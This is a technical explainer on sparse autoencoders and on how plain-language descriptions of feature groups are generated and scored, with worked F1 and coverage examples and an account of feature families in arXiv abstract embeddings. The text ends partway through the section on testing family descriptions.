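# Plain-language descriptions of groups of sparse autoencoder features, and how faithful they are

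## Sparse autoencoders and the automated description of features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network trained to split the internal activity of another neural network, usually a language model, into a large number of separate parts called features. Only a few features are active on any one piece of text. One feature might be active on Hebrew script, another on DNA sequences. The features don't come with labels, so finding out what a feature responds to means looking at the texts on which it is active. Since one SAE can have millions of features, researchers mostly use a language model to do this. It reads a sample of those texts and writes a short description of what they share.

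A group description is a single plain-language description of several related features. It saves a lot of reading, but it can fit some members of the group and not others, a problem that a description of one feature cannot have. Researchers test group descriptions with methods they first built in 2023 and 2024 for single neurons and features.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called its activations, and in some parts of the network each number is the output of one neuron. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) show that a model can't be understood by working out what each neuron stands for, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. They studied a very small language model with a single layer and 512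 neurons in its multilayer perceptron (MLP), the block that processes each token position separately. One of those neurons responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. This works as long as few features are active at the same time. Bricken and colleagues give a toy example in which a neuron that responds to several features lowers the loss even without superposition. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and the text contains four equally common, mutually exclusive features A, B, C and D, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron turns on only for A, the model predicts perfectly in that case and guesses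 among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. The second arrangement predicts better but makes the neuron harder to interpret. This is partly why the group stopped trying to train models with interpretable neurons and instead decomposed the activations of an ordinary model after training.

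### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let $x$ be the list of $d$ activation numbers at one token. The SAE has $n$ features, with $n$ usually much larger than $d$. Its first half, the encoder, computes one value per feature. In the form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, adapted from earlier work on k-sparse autoencoders, the encoder is

$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}))$$

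where $b_{\text{pre}}$ is a learned offset and $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a matrix with one row per feature. The TopK step keeps the $k$ largest values and sets all others to zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the input from what is left:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature in the model's activation space. Training adjusts both matrices and the offset to reduce the reconstruction loss $\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$, the sum of the squared differences between the input and its copy.

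A toy SAE has three activation numbers, four features and $k = 2$. Its offset is zero, its feature directions are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), and its encoder uses the same four directions. The input $x$ = (3.0, 0.5, 1.0) gives the features the values 3.0, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.1, where the last is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1.0. TopK keeps 3.0 and 1.1. The decoder adds 3.0 times the first direction to 1.1 times the fourth and returns (3.0, 0.66, 0.88). The differences from the input are 0, 0.16 and 0.12, so the loss is 0.0256 + 0.0144 = 0.04.

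The third feature's direction is present in the input, but its activation is zero because a neighbouring feature scored a tenth higher. Trained SAEs show a related and more troublesome effect called feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on cases where a more specific feature activates instead.

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and a penalty $\lambda\|z\|_1$ on the sum of the activations to keep most of them at zero. The penalty also shrinks the activations that remain. TopK removes the penalty and lets the researcher choose the number of active features directly. Many variants have followed. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) lets the number of active features differ from one input to the next, and *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compares seven designs across more than 200 trained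 SAEs. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) still uses plain TopK to avoid this shrinkage.

In the 2023 study, a blinded annotator, who was one of the authors, found features much easier to interpret than neurons. The annotator rated samples from 162 features and neurons on a scale where scores above 8 roughly meant "quite interpretable," according to the authors. The median feature sample scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning that the annotator could not form even a hypothesis. The gap is large, but it comes from one rater and one tiny model.

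The method scales to large models. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on activations from GPT-4, and only 7% of the features were dead, meaning never active over 10 million tokens. But the SAE's reconstruction of those activations is far from perfect. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with this reconstruction, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Even a perfect description of every feature would therefore leave much of the model undescribed.

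### How a language model describes one feature

The automated procedure slightly predates its use on SAEs. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write and then score a description for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an earlier and much smaller model. A little over 1,000 descriptions scored 0.8 or more, and the vast majority scored poorly, which is roughly what one would expect for polysemantic neurons. Later that year, Bricken and colleagues used a version of the procedure on SAE features, with Claude writing the descriptions, and got significantly better predictions than for neurons.

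Most later work follows the version that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues describe in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2025, first circulated in 2024). They run the model under study over 10 million tokens of web text and record where each feature is active. For each feature, they pick 40 snippets of 32 tokens in which it is active, put brackets around the active tokens, and list the strength of each activation after the snippet. They then ask a second language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to describe concisely what the snippets have in common. In one demonstration in the prompt, the marked text is "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and part of "more than meets the eye", and the answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment." They estimate the cost at $200 per million features.

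In this pipeline, the describing model receives only texts that activate the feature. Texts that don't activate it are introduced during scoring, but they can also help in writing the description. OpenAI reported higher scores when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples to its description and then revised it based on the neuron's responses to them.

The choice of snippets can strongly affect the describing model's output. When Paulo and colleagues showed it only the strongest activations of one feature, it described buffers, things that separate or protect. When they showed it snippets from the whole range of activation strengths, the description also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and a judge model using the description to recognise the feature's texts was right 93% of the time, up from 74%. For another feature, the strongest snippets gave a clear description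 about food and leftovers (89%), while the full range gave a vague one about tokens near prepositions and articles (54%, where guessing would score 50%). Sampling the whole range gives better scores on average, but it risks descriptions too broad to mean much. This trade-off is bound to be sharper when the snippets come from several features.

### How a second model scores the description

All the common scores measure how well a judge model can use a description to predict where a feature is active. The judge gets the description and some new text, but not the feature's activations.

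**Simulation** is the original test, from Bills and colleagues. The judge predicts an activation strength for every token, and the score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and true strengths. For true activations $a_i$ with mean $\bar{a}$ and predictions $s_i$ with mean $\bar{s}$,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar{a})(s_i-\bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar{a})^2 \sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})^2}}$$

A value of 1 means the two rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they have no linear relation. If the true activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 4, 0 and the judge predicts 0, 2, 6, 0, then $r$ = 16/√(12 × 24) ≈ 0.94. The judge guessed too high on two tokens but still scores well because the correlation ignores overall scale.

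**Detection** is a simpler task, in which the judge reads a whole snippet and says whether the feature activates anywhere in it. Paulo and colleagues typically use 100 activating and 100 non-activating snippets per feature. If the judge says yes to 80 of the activating snippets and no to 70 of the non-activating ones, the detection score is (80 + 70)/200 = 0.75.

**Fuzzing** tests a description on individual tokens. Each snippet has some tokens marked, which may or may not be the ones on which the feature is active, and the judge decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. For a feature about American football positions, the judge should accept a snippet with "tight end" marked and reject one with "about" and "men" marked. If the judge is right on 160 of 200 snippets, the fuzzing score is 160/200 = 0.80.

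Some studies report **F1** instead of accuracy. Precision is the share of accepted snippets that activate the feature, and recall is the share of activating snippets that the judge accepts. F1 combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$. In the detection example, the judge accepted 80 activating snippets and wrongly accepted 30 others, so precision is 80/110 ≈ 0.73, recall is 0.80 and F1 is 0.76. A blog post by EleutherAI, the research group behind this pipeline, illustrates the difference between precision and recall with a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" has high recall but low precision, while "stop after don't" has high precision but misses the "won't" cases.

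Paulo and colleagues compared the tests for cost and for agreement with human ratings of 81 descriptions. They measured agreement with Spearman correlation, the Pearson correlation of ranks.

| Score | The judge model's task | Cost per 100,000 features, Llama 70B as judge | Agreement with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict a strength for every token | $3,600 | 0.60 |
| Detection | Decide whether the snippet activates the feature | $588 | 0.59 |
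| Fuzzing | Decide whether the right tokens carry the marks | $676 | 0.69 |

Detection and fuzzing scores match human judgments about as well as simulation scores do and take less compute to produce, which explains why these two tests have largely displaced simulation. The same description can score very differently across tests. One description, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection because it identified the right words but gave almost no help with the kind of text around them. Another, about web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation because the judge could tell a link from ordinary text but could not tell which part of the link mattered.

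In one set of experiments on Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, the median description score was 0.76 for fuzzing and 0.74 for detection. Random descriptions scored 0.51. A quarter of the descriptions scored below about 0.63 on detection, so public lists of feature descriptions will include many that are not very useful. A low score can result from a poor description or from a feature with no clear meaning. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, separate the two causes by leaving the description out. They show a judge four snippets that activate a feature and one that does not, and ask for the odd one out. Human judges picked it 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

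The basic procedure has changed little since. SAEBench uses it as its interpretability test, and the descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, still come from top-activating texts. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) use those descriptions as training data for a different approach. They work with the 262,000-feature SAEs in Gemma Scope 2, a set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models. They insert a feature's decoder direction into a language model's activations and fine-tune the model to describe the feature without using example texts. The best version's descriptions agreed with Neuronpedia's for 56% of features in a strictly filtered sample from the whole dictionary, which is promising but well short of what would be needed to replace the basic procedure. When they inserted several directions at once, the model produced a description that combined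 their meanings, a result directly relevant to describing groups of features.

### Feature splitting and the case for describing groups

SAE features tend to come in clusters, and the clusters grow as the dictionary gets larger. Bricken and colleagues named this feature splitting. Their clearest example is base64, a scheme for writing binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. An SAE with 512 features had one base64 feature, an SAE with 4,096 had three, and an SAE with 16,384 had many more.

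One of the three base64 features responds mostly to letters and another to digits. This division probably comes from the way the model's text is split into tokens. Two neighbouring digits would merge into a single token, so after a lone digit the next token is unlikely to be another digit, which is useful for prediction. The third feature looked arbitrary until researchers decoded its texts and found base64 that encodes ordinary ASCII text. Together, the three seem to cover everything that the single feature in the smaller SAE covered. A group description reading "base64 strings" would be true of all three, but it would omit the third feature's link to ASCII text, which researchers found only by decoding the strings.

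Splitting can go much further than this. One of the larger SAEs in the same study has over a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different context, such as mathematical prose. Reading a separate description of each would be a poor use of time, and reading descriptions of every feature in a large SAE is infeasible. At ten seconds per description, the 16 million features of the GPT-4 SAE would take about five years of nonstop reading. Paulo and colleagues also cite work from 2024 in which a significant fraction of descriptions could not distinguish a feature from others very similar to it. In such cases, replacing ten nearly interchangeable descriptions with one loses less information than it seems to.

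Bricken and colleagues suggest that a small SAE's dictionary can serve as a "summary" of a larger one. They conjecture that there is some ideal set of fine-grained features, and that an SAE too small to represent them all learns broader features that cover roughly the same ground. But the broad features do not match up neatly with the narrow ones. When Bricken and colleagues linked features across SAEs of different sizes by how much their activations overlapped, they found that some features split and others merged, so the links were more complicated than a tree. An alternative to using a smaller SAE is to group the features of one large SAE into families, usually a broad feature with several narrower ones. This keeps the fine distinctions available, but somebody has to decide where each family ends.

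### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Researchers also group features when they study how features influence one another, mostly using a relative of the SAE called a transcoder. An SAE reconstructs the activations it receives, whereas a transcoder, as *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) defines it, takes an MLP's input and predicts that MLP's output through a layer of sparse features, so that the features stand in for the MLP's computation. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) distinguishes per-layer transcoders, which imitate one MLP each, from cross-layer transcoders, which also predict contributions to the outputs of all later MLPs. After replacing the MLPs with transcoders, researchers can draw an attribution graph, a method that *Circuit Tracing* introduced in 2025. For one prompt, the graph records how strongly each active feature and each input token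 directly affects the other features and the model's output, with "error nodes" for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for openly published models. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, even short prompts produce graphs with thousands of nodes, so researchers collect related features into supernodes and treat each as a single node with a single label. They have mostly done this by hand. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a language model instead, and groups plain MLP neurons in the same way as transcoder features. Neurons and transcoder features may be similar, since *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise".

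## What a group description claims, and how a score can mislead

A researcher who labels a supernode "base64 strings" could mean that its features activate on base64 strings and on little else. The same label could mean that the features have base64 in common, or that the group makes the model write base64. These claims are often true together, but they don't have to be, and no single test checks all of them.

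### Three claims behind one label

Let $N_i$ be the set of texts on which member $i$ of a group activates, and let $D$ be the set of texts that fit the description. The union claim is that $D$ matches

$$U = N_1 \cup N_2 \cup \dots \cup N_m,$$

the set of all texts that activate at least one of the $m$ members. Researchers need this claim whenever the group stands in for its members, as a supernode does in an attribution graph. It fails if a text activates a member without fitting the description, and also if a text fits the description without activating any member. A test therefore needs texts from every member and texts that activate none of them.

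The shared-property claim is weaker. Suppose one feature activates on Texan cities and another on Texan politicians. Both have to do with Texas, although many texts about Texas activate neither. Here $D$ has to contain $U$ but can be much larger, so texts that fit the description and activate nothing don't refute it. Such claims are easy to satisfy, since "English text" is true of most groups. An informative description has to fit these members better than it fits members of other groups, and the natural test is to mix members with outsiders and have a judge model pick out the ones that fit.

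The effect claim is about the model's output, so lists of activating texts can't settle it. The base64 feature for digits, for example, is useful to the model because of what it implies about the next token. To test an effect claim, researchers have to change the group's activations and measure how the output changes. They have to change the whole group, because a concept can survive if they leave out some of the features that carry it. Karvonen and colleagues make this point about SAEBench's ablation tests, which set between 5 and 500 features to zero and measure how much worse simple classifiers perform.

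Researchers often write a description with one claim in mind and test another. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced feature families and wrote a "superfeature" description for each. For single features, they prompted a model for the concepts that the activating texts "share in common", summarised in one to eight words. They built the family's description from these summaries, so it describes a shared property. They then tested the union claim by checking whether a judge could use the description to predict activations. A poor score could therefore mean that the family's features share nothing, or that they share something much broader than what they respond to.

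A description can also be right on one prompt and wrong elsewhere. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, the prompt determines how finely the language model should group features. On a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for the surrounding Southern states might form one supernode and Texas features another. This grouping is sensible for that graph, but it doesn't show whether "Southern states" would predict the same features' activations on ordinary web text.

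### Two definitions of a family

The texts that a group description should fit also depend on how a group is defined, and the definitions conflict. O'Neill and colleagues define a family as a frequently active parent feature and several rarer children in the same SAE. They expect each child to activate together with the parent but seldom with the other children. To check this, they divide parent–child co-activation by co-activation among the children. The median ratios were 11.0, 11.8 and 6.9 in three SAEs trained on astronomy abstracts, which fits their expectation well, but only 2.4, 3.5 and 1.2 in three trained on computer science abstracts. At 1.2, the children activate with one another almost as often as with their parent.

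Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, define a family as several features that tend to activate together. Their formal condition is that the members' activation sets have a non-empty intersection:

$$N_1 \cap N_2 \cap \dots \cap N_m \neq \varnothing.$$

If a parent has two children that never activate on the same text, O'Neill and colleagues would call the three features a textbook family. Under the 2026 condition, each child forms a family with the parent, but the three features together do not. The children look more like the products of feature splitting, except that in splitting the broad feature belongs to a smaller SAE. In another way, the 2026 condition is very loose, because three features that each activate on thousands of texts would satisfy it if they had a single text in common.

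Adding a member to a group can only enlarge the union of the inputs that activate its members, and can only shrink the intersection. The intersection can also have a meaning that none of the members has. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Zhang and colleagues found one feature for forms of "add" and another for sorting verbs. The two were active together on "add", "insert" and "delete", and a rule describing this overlap reached an F1 of 0.94. Rules fitted 31% of such overlaps well, but some of the others had no meaning despite heavy co-activation. In an SAE trained on image embeddings, the best single feature for the tench, a fish, had an F1 of 0.446, and requiring five features to be active at once raised it to 0.768. Groups defined by joint activation are worth studying, but a description of what happens when all members are active does not summarize the members. If a group contains a parent and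 its mutually exclusive children, such a description would apply to no texts, because the children are never active together.

Co-activation is also weak evidence that features share a common description. Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on two-dimensional clusters of points whose labels contained no hierarchy, but a hierarchy still appeared. The activation regions for inner clusters covered 92–95% of their outer neighbours, compared with 70–73% in the other direction. They conclude that apparent families can come from the geometry of the activation regions rather than from meaning. Two-dimensional clusters are very different from language, but I expect any method that finds families by co-activation alone to pick up some groups of this kind.

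### Coverage and precision

For the union claim, the basic quantity is the coverage of one child, the share of its activating texts that fit the description:

$$c_i = \frac{|D \cap N_i|}{|N_i|}.$$

There are two ways to combine these values for the whole group. One averages over children, and the other pools all the texts first:

$$C_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i, \qquad C_{\text{pool}} = \frac{|D \cap U|}{|U|}.$$

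When the children don't overlap, pooled coverage is an average weighted by how often each child activates, so a description can miss every rare child and still score well. Averaged coverage counts rare and common children equally, which makes it more useful for learning what is in the family. Pooled coverage is more useful for predicting when the family is active. To see which child a description leaves out, a reader needs the separate values $c_i$.

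Precision is the share of fitting texts that activate at least one member:

$$P = \frac{|D \cap U|}{|D|}.$$

Pooled coverage is recall, so F1 for a group is $2PC_{\text{pool}}/(P + C_{\text{pool}})$. In a real test, a judge model decides which texts belong to $D$, and its mistakes count against the description.

Coverage is easy to estimate from a sample of each child's texts. Precision is harder to estimate because it depends on how common the non-activating texts are, and in most tests the designers choose that proportion.

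### A worked example

A family of three child features might be tested on 10,000 texts from a food website. The first child activates on 600 texts about bread, the second on 300 about cakes and the third on 100 about pastry, with no overlap. One candidate description of the family, "recipes", fits 5,000 texts, including all 1,000 that activate a child. The other, "bread", fits exactly the 600 texts that activate the first child.

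Over the whole corpus, "recipes" has a coverage of 1 and a precision of 1,000/5,000 = 0.20. Its F1 is 2 × 0.20 × 1/1.20 = 0.33. "Bread" has a precision of 1 and a pooled coverage of 600/1,000 = 0.60, so its F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.60/1.60 = 0.75.

Now suppose a researcher draws 100 texts from each child and adds 300 random texts from the 9,000 that activate none. "Recipes" fits all 300 activating texts. It also fits 4,000 of the 9,000 non-activating texts, so it should wrongly accept about 133 of the 300 drawn from them. Its precision is 300/433 = 0.69, and its F1 rises to 0.82. "Bread" fits only 100 of the 300 activating texts, so its coverage drops to 0.33 and its F1 to 2 × 1 × 0.33/1.33 = 0.50. "Recipes" now ranks above "Bread", reversing the earlier order, although the features and descriptions are the same.

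The researcher made two changes at once, and it helps to separate them:

| Test texts | F1 of "recipes" | F1 of "bread" |
|---|---|---|
| Whole corpus | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Children sampled equally, corpus share of non-activating texts | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Children sampled by frequency, half the texts non-activating | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Children sampled equally, half the texts non-activating | 0.82 | 0.50 |

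The reversal comes from the share of non-activating texts. Sampling the children equally only widens the resulting gap. Nine in ten texts in the corpus activate nothing, so overly broad descriptions are penalized much more heavily there than in the balanced test. Even a description that fits every text on the website would score 0.67 in the balanced test, well ahead of "bread", compared with 0.18 on the corpus.

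Neither candidate is a good group description. "Bread" has coverages of 1, 0 and 0 for the three children, and the group doesn't activate on four of every five texts that "recipes" fits. A single F1 value doesn't show either problem. Readers can still calculate corpus precision from the balanced test if the researcher reports how often the group activates. For "recipes", the false acceptance rate of 133/300 implies about 4,000 wrongly accepted texts among the 9,000, so its precision is again 0.20.

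Accuracy has the opposite weakness when most of the texts are non-activating, because a judge can score well by rejecting every text. For each feature, SAEBench uses ten random sequences, two with the strongest activations, and two sampled in proportion to activation strength. If none of the random sequences activates the feature, a judge that rejects all 14 is right on 10 and scores 0.71. With equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts, it would score 0.50.

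Zhang and colleagues give an identity that makes the difference between the two scores clear. In terms of the number of texts,

$$F_1 = 1 - \frac{|D \mathbin{\triangle} U|}{|D| + |U|},$$

where $D \mathbin{\triangle} U$ contains the texts that belong to one set but not the other. Accuracy over the corpus depends only on the size of this disagreement, while F1 also depends on the size of $D$. On the food website, a description that fits nothing disagrees with the features on 1,000 texts, which gives an accuracy of 0.90 and an F1 of 0. A description that fits all the bread, cake and pastry texts plus 1,500 others disagrees on 1,500, which gives a lower accuracy, 0.85, but an F1 of 1 − 1,500/3,500 = 0.57.

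### What hard negatives change

Random non-activating texts are often too easy to distinguish from activating ones. A hard negative is a text that resembles the described concept but activates no member of the group. If the description is "recipes", a soup recipe that activates none of the group's features would be a hard negative.

If all 300 non-activating texts in the balanced test are such recipes, "recipes" accepts every one of them. Its precision falls to 300/600 = 0.50 and its F1 to 0.67. The F1 of "bread" stays at 0.50 because, by construction, every text that fits it activates the first child, so "recipes" still ranks higher. The hard negatives restore the original ranking if the researcher also samples the children by frequency, which raises the F1 of "bread" to 0.75. With equal sampling, the two descriptions would tie at 600 hard negatives.

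Using only hard negatives is unfair in the other direction. "Recipes" correctly rules out 5,000 texts on the website, but on this test it scores the same as a description that fits everything. Hard negatives also depend on the description they resemble, so scores for two descriptions aren't comparable if each is tested on its own set. A better test would use the same mixture of random and hard negatives for both descriptions and report errors on each kind separately.

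Zhang and colleagues report a case in which the choice of test texts greatly changed the score. They searched 36 of the SAEBench SAEs for features that represent the first letter of a token. A rule describing the feature for "b" scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but had an F1 of only 0.55 over the whole vocabulary. The feature also activates on tokens such as "getBean" and "listBox", and they think such features represent something like "the letter near the start". This rule described a single feature, but a group description could easily go wrong in the same way.

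Picking the label with the highest F1 can also give the wrong label. In experiments on synthetic clusters, Zhang and colleagues selected a set of jointly active features for each concept, then labelled that set with whichever concept gave the best F1. The label was wrong about 80% of the time when the concept's region contained another whole concept, but less than 5% of the time when the concept was nested inside another's region. Most of the wrong labels named the concept that lay most fully inside the region, so the highest score can go to a name that is too narrow.

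### Writing from descriptions or from texts

A language model can write a group description from the members' existing descriptions or from a pool of texts that activate those members. O'Neill and colleagues and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* both use the existing descriptions.

This takes little compute and gives every child equal weight. On the food website, the pastry feature would contribute one description out of three, although it accounts for only a tenth of the activating texts. But every mistake in those descriptions carries over, and the describing model has no information about how often each child activates. It also can't find a common property that the descriptions omit. When O'Neill and colleagues matched features across SAEs of different sizes, one group contained features for luminous blue variables (LBV), Lemaître–Tolman–Bondi models (LTB) and Lyman-break galaxies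 (LBG). These topics have little to do with one another, and O'Neill and colleagues suspect that the grouping reflects their similar abbreviations. A model given only the three descriptions would probably write something vague about astrophysics.

Descriptions are an even worse guide to joint activation. Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, built an SAE in which each final feature can activate only when two broader components are both active. One component's description lists three unrelated things: the suffix "-like", geographical directions and spiritual concepts. Another component responds to "specific terms, names, and abbreviations". The feature that combines them responds to medical terms for steroids and hormones, which nobody could have predicted from the two components' descriptions.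 The combined feature's own description scored 0.84.

Pooling texts could let the describing model detect the abbreviations or the steroids, but the result depends on which texts are sampled. A random sample of five from the 1,000 activating texts on the food website would include none about pastry 59% of the time. A sample of forty would almost always include some, but only about four on average, and the describing model could easily treat them as noise. Choosing the strongest activations may be worse, because a child whose activations tend to be larger could fill the whole sample. Drawing the same number of texts from each child avoids both problems.

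The sample also has to cover each member's range of activation strengths. In the component with three meanings, Kurochkin and colleagues found that each meaning was concentrated in a different range. The geographical one was mostly in the middle half, so a sample of only the strongest activations would tend to miss it. This finding comes from inspecting one component, but it agrees with what Paulo and colleagues found for the feature that responds to both buffers and Buffy.

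Pooling causes a further problem if the describing model can't tell which text came from which member. Three clear themes can then look like one confusing theme, and the easiest way to cover them all is with a description as broad as "recipes". Labelling the texts by member should help, as should supplying each member's description with a few of its texts. Whichever method researchers use, they need to test the description on texts that weren't used to produce it, directly or indirectly. They can easily overlook indirect use when they write from existing descriptions, because another language model has already read some of the members' strongest activating texts to produce those descriptions.

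## Predicting activations on unseen text: feature families in arXiv abstracts

O'Neill and colleagues scored their descriptions of feature families from six SAEs by having a judge model predict activations, and the judge did fairly well on most families. It is hard to tell how much of that success comes from the families being real groups, because the study has no scores for individual child features and no comparison with arbitrary groups of features.

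### Features of whole abstracts

O'Neill and colleagues collected the abstracts of about 272,000 astrophysics papers and 153,000 machine-learning papers from arXiv, a website where scientists post papers, often before peer review. They label the machine-learning papers as computer science. They used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small model to turn each abstract into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the whole text, and trained separate TopK SAEs on the embeddings from each field.

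Because the SAE receives one embedding per abstract, each feature is either active or inactive for the whole abstract. Many of the features represent topics, such as the cosmic microwave background, but some represent kinds of writing. GPT-4o described one feature as "Critique or refutation of theories", and one of that feature's strongest activations is on the abstract of "What if string theory has no de Sitter vacua?" Abstracts are probably easier than ordinary web text, since each one is already a summary. The judge also never has to identify which word activates a feature, so the scores may not carry over to the token-level features of a language model.

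Most of the results concern three sizes of SAE:

| SAE | Features | Active features per abstract | Share of abstracts that activate the average feature | Variance missing from the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE16 | 3,072 | 16 | 0.52% | 23% |
| SAE32 | 6,144 | 32 | 0.52% | 16% |
| SAE64 | 9,216 | 64 | 0.69% | 12% |

The fourth column is the third divided by the second. In astrophysics, it means the average feature is active on about 1,400 abstracts in the two smaller SAEs and 1,900 in the largest. The last column is nearly the same in both fields.

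### Which features can join a family

Only features with good descriptions of their own can join a family. To describe a feature, GPT-4o reads the five abstracts that activate it most strongly, along with some random abstracts that don't. It is prompted to choose the simplest concept that the five abstracts share and the random ones lack.

A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then acts as the judge. It gets the description and six abstracts, three that activate the feature and three that don't. It rates the abstracts one at a time, giving each a confidence from −1 (certainly inactive) to +1 (certainly active). O'Neill and colleagues calculate the Pearson correlation between these confidences and the true labels, coded as −1 or +1. They also calculate F1, counting any positive confidence as a prediction that the feature is active. A feature can enter a family only if both scores are at least 0.8.

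With six abstracts, an F1 threshold of 0.8 allows one mistake. Missing one activating abstract gives 0.80 and wrongly accepting one non-activating abstract gives 0.86, but any two mistakes give 0.75 or less. Under the correlation threshold, one confident mistake is enough to exclude a feature. If the judge answers +1 or −1 every time and gets one abstract wrong, the correlation is only 0.71. The feature is kept if the judge wrongly accepts one abstract with a confidence of 0.2 and is certain and correct about the other five, which gives a correlation of 0.89.

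Some features will pass by luck. A judge that is right 80% of the time when using a certain description would still make at most one mistake in about 66% of six-abstract tests. If researchers retested the admitted features on new abstracts, the average score would almost certainly fall, so a member's 0.8 is a generous estimate of its description's quality.

### Building a family from co-activation

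O'Neill and colleagues start by counting, for every pair of admitted features, the abstracts on which both are active. They divide this count $C_{ij}$ by the number of abstracts $f_i$ that activate one of the two features:

$$C_{ij}^{\text{norm}} = \frac{C_{ij}}{f_i + \epsilon}$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero. They then drop every link with a value below 0.1 and build a maximum spanning tree, the set of links that connects the features without any loops and has the largest total weight. One way to build it is to add links from strongest to weakest, skipping any that would close a loop.

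Each link in the tree points from the more frequent feature to the rarer one. A feature that no link points to is a root. A depth-first search from each root finds every feature below it, and these features form a family with the root as the parent. The researchers then remove the parents, rebuild the tree from the remaining features and search again, for three rounds in total. The researchers treat two families as duplicates if they share more than 60% of their combined members.

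In an invented example of the procedure, the feature "galaxies" is active on 1,000 abstracts, "spiral galaxies" on 300, "dark matter" on 250, "dwarf galaxies" on 200 and "galactic bars" on 100. The formula gives two values for each pair of features, depending on which feature's frequency is the divisor, and the paper doesn't specify which value the tree uses. The example divides by the rarer feature's frequency, so a value of 0.90 means that the more frequent feature is active on 90% of the abstracts on which the rarer one is active.

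| Pair | Shared abstracts | Normalized value | First round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxies, spiral galaxies | 270 | 0.90 | Keep |
| Galaxies, dwarf galaxies | 170 | 0.85 | Keep |
| Galaxies, galactic bars | 80 | 0.80 | Keep |
| Spiral galaxies, galactic bars | 60 | 0.60 | Skip: closes a loop |
| Galaxies, dark matter | 100 | 0.40 | Keep |
| Dark matter, dwarf galaxies | 60 | 0.30 | Skip: closes a loop |
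| Spiral galaxies, dark matter | 20 | 0.08 | Drop: below 0.1 |
| Spiral galaxies, dwarf galaxies | 9 | 0.045 | Drop: below 0.1 |
| Dark matter, galactic bars | 3 | 0.03 | Drop: below 0.1 |
| Dwarf galaxies, galactic bars | 2 | 0.02 | Drop: below 0.1 |

In the first round, all four remaining links join "galaxies" to a rarer feature, so they form one family of five with "galaxies" as the parent. The second round starts without "galaxies", so the two links that would have closed loops can now stay. They produce two small families: "spiral galaxies" with "galactic bars", and "dark matter" with "dwarf galaxies". After the second round removes "spiral galaxies" and "dark matter", the last two features have a link of only 0.02, so the third round produces no families. Each small family shares two of five features with the large one, an overlap of 40%, and deduplication keeps both.

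The family of spiral galaxies and galactic bars makes sense, because many spiral galaxies have bars. The other small family is more doubtful. "Dark matter" becomes the parent of "dwarf galaxies" only because it is more frequent, and it is active on just 30% of the dwarf galaxy abstracts. The threshold of 0.1 would allow much weaker links. Even those links are unlikely to be accidental, since an average feature in SAE16 would be active on only about 0.5% of another feature's abstracts by chance. But two features can be associated without one being a broader version of the other.

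Each family contains features from only one SAE, which avoids a problem with grouping features by how they split. O'Neill and colleagues also traced features from SAE16 to SAE64, once directly and once through SAE32, by matching each feature in the larger SAE to the one with the most similar direction in the smaller SAE. If features split cleanly, both routes should lead to the same group in SAE64. Some groups matched perfectly, but nearly all of those had three features or fewer. For most of the others, the overlap was between 0 and 0.6.

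### Describing a family and testing the description

GPT-4o writes each family's "superfeature" description from the descriptions of its members. One family in the astrophysics SAE64, "Machine Learning", has eight features with descriptions such as "Deep learning", "Transformers", "Gaussian Processes" and "Regression analysis". This family's description is easy to write and probably true of every member.

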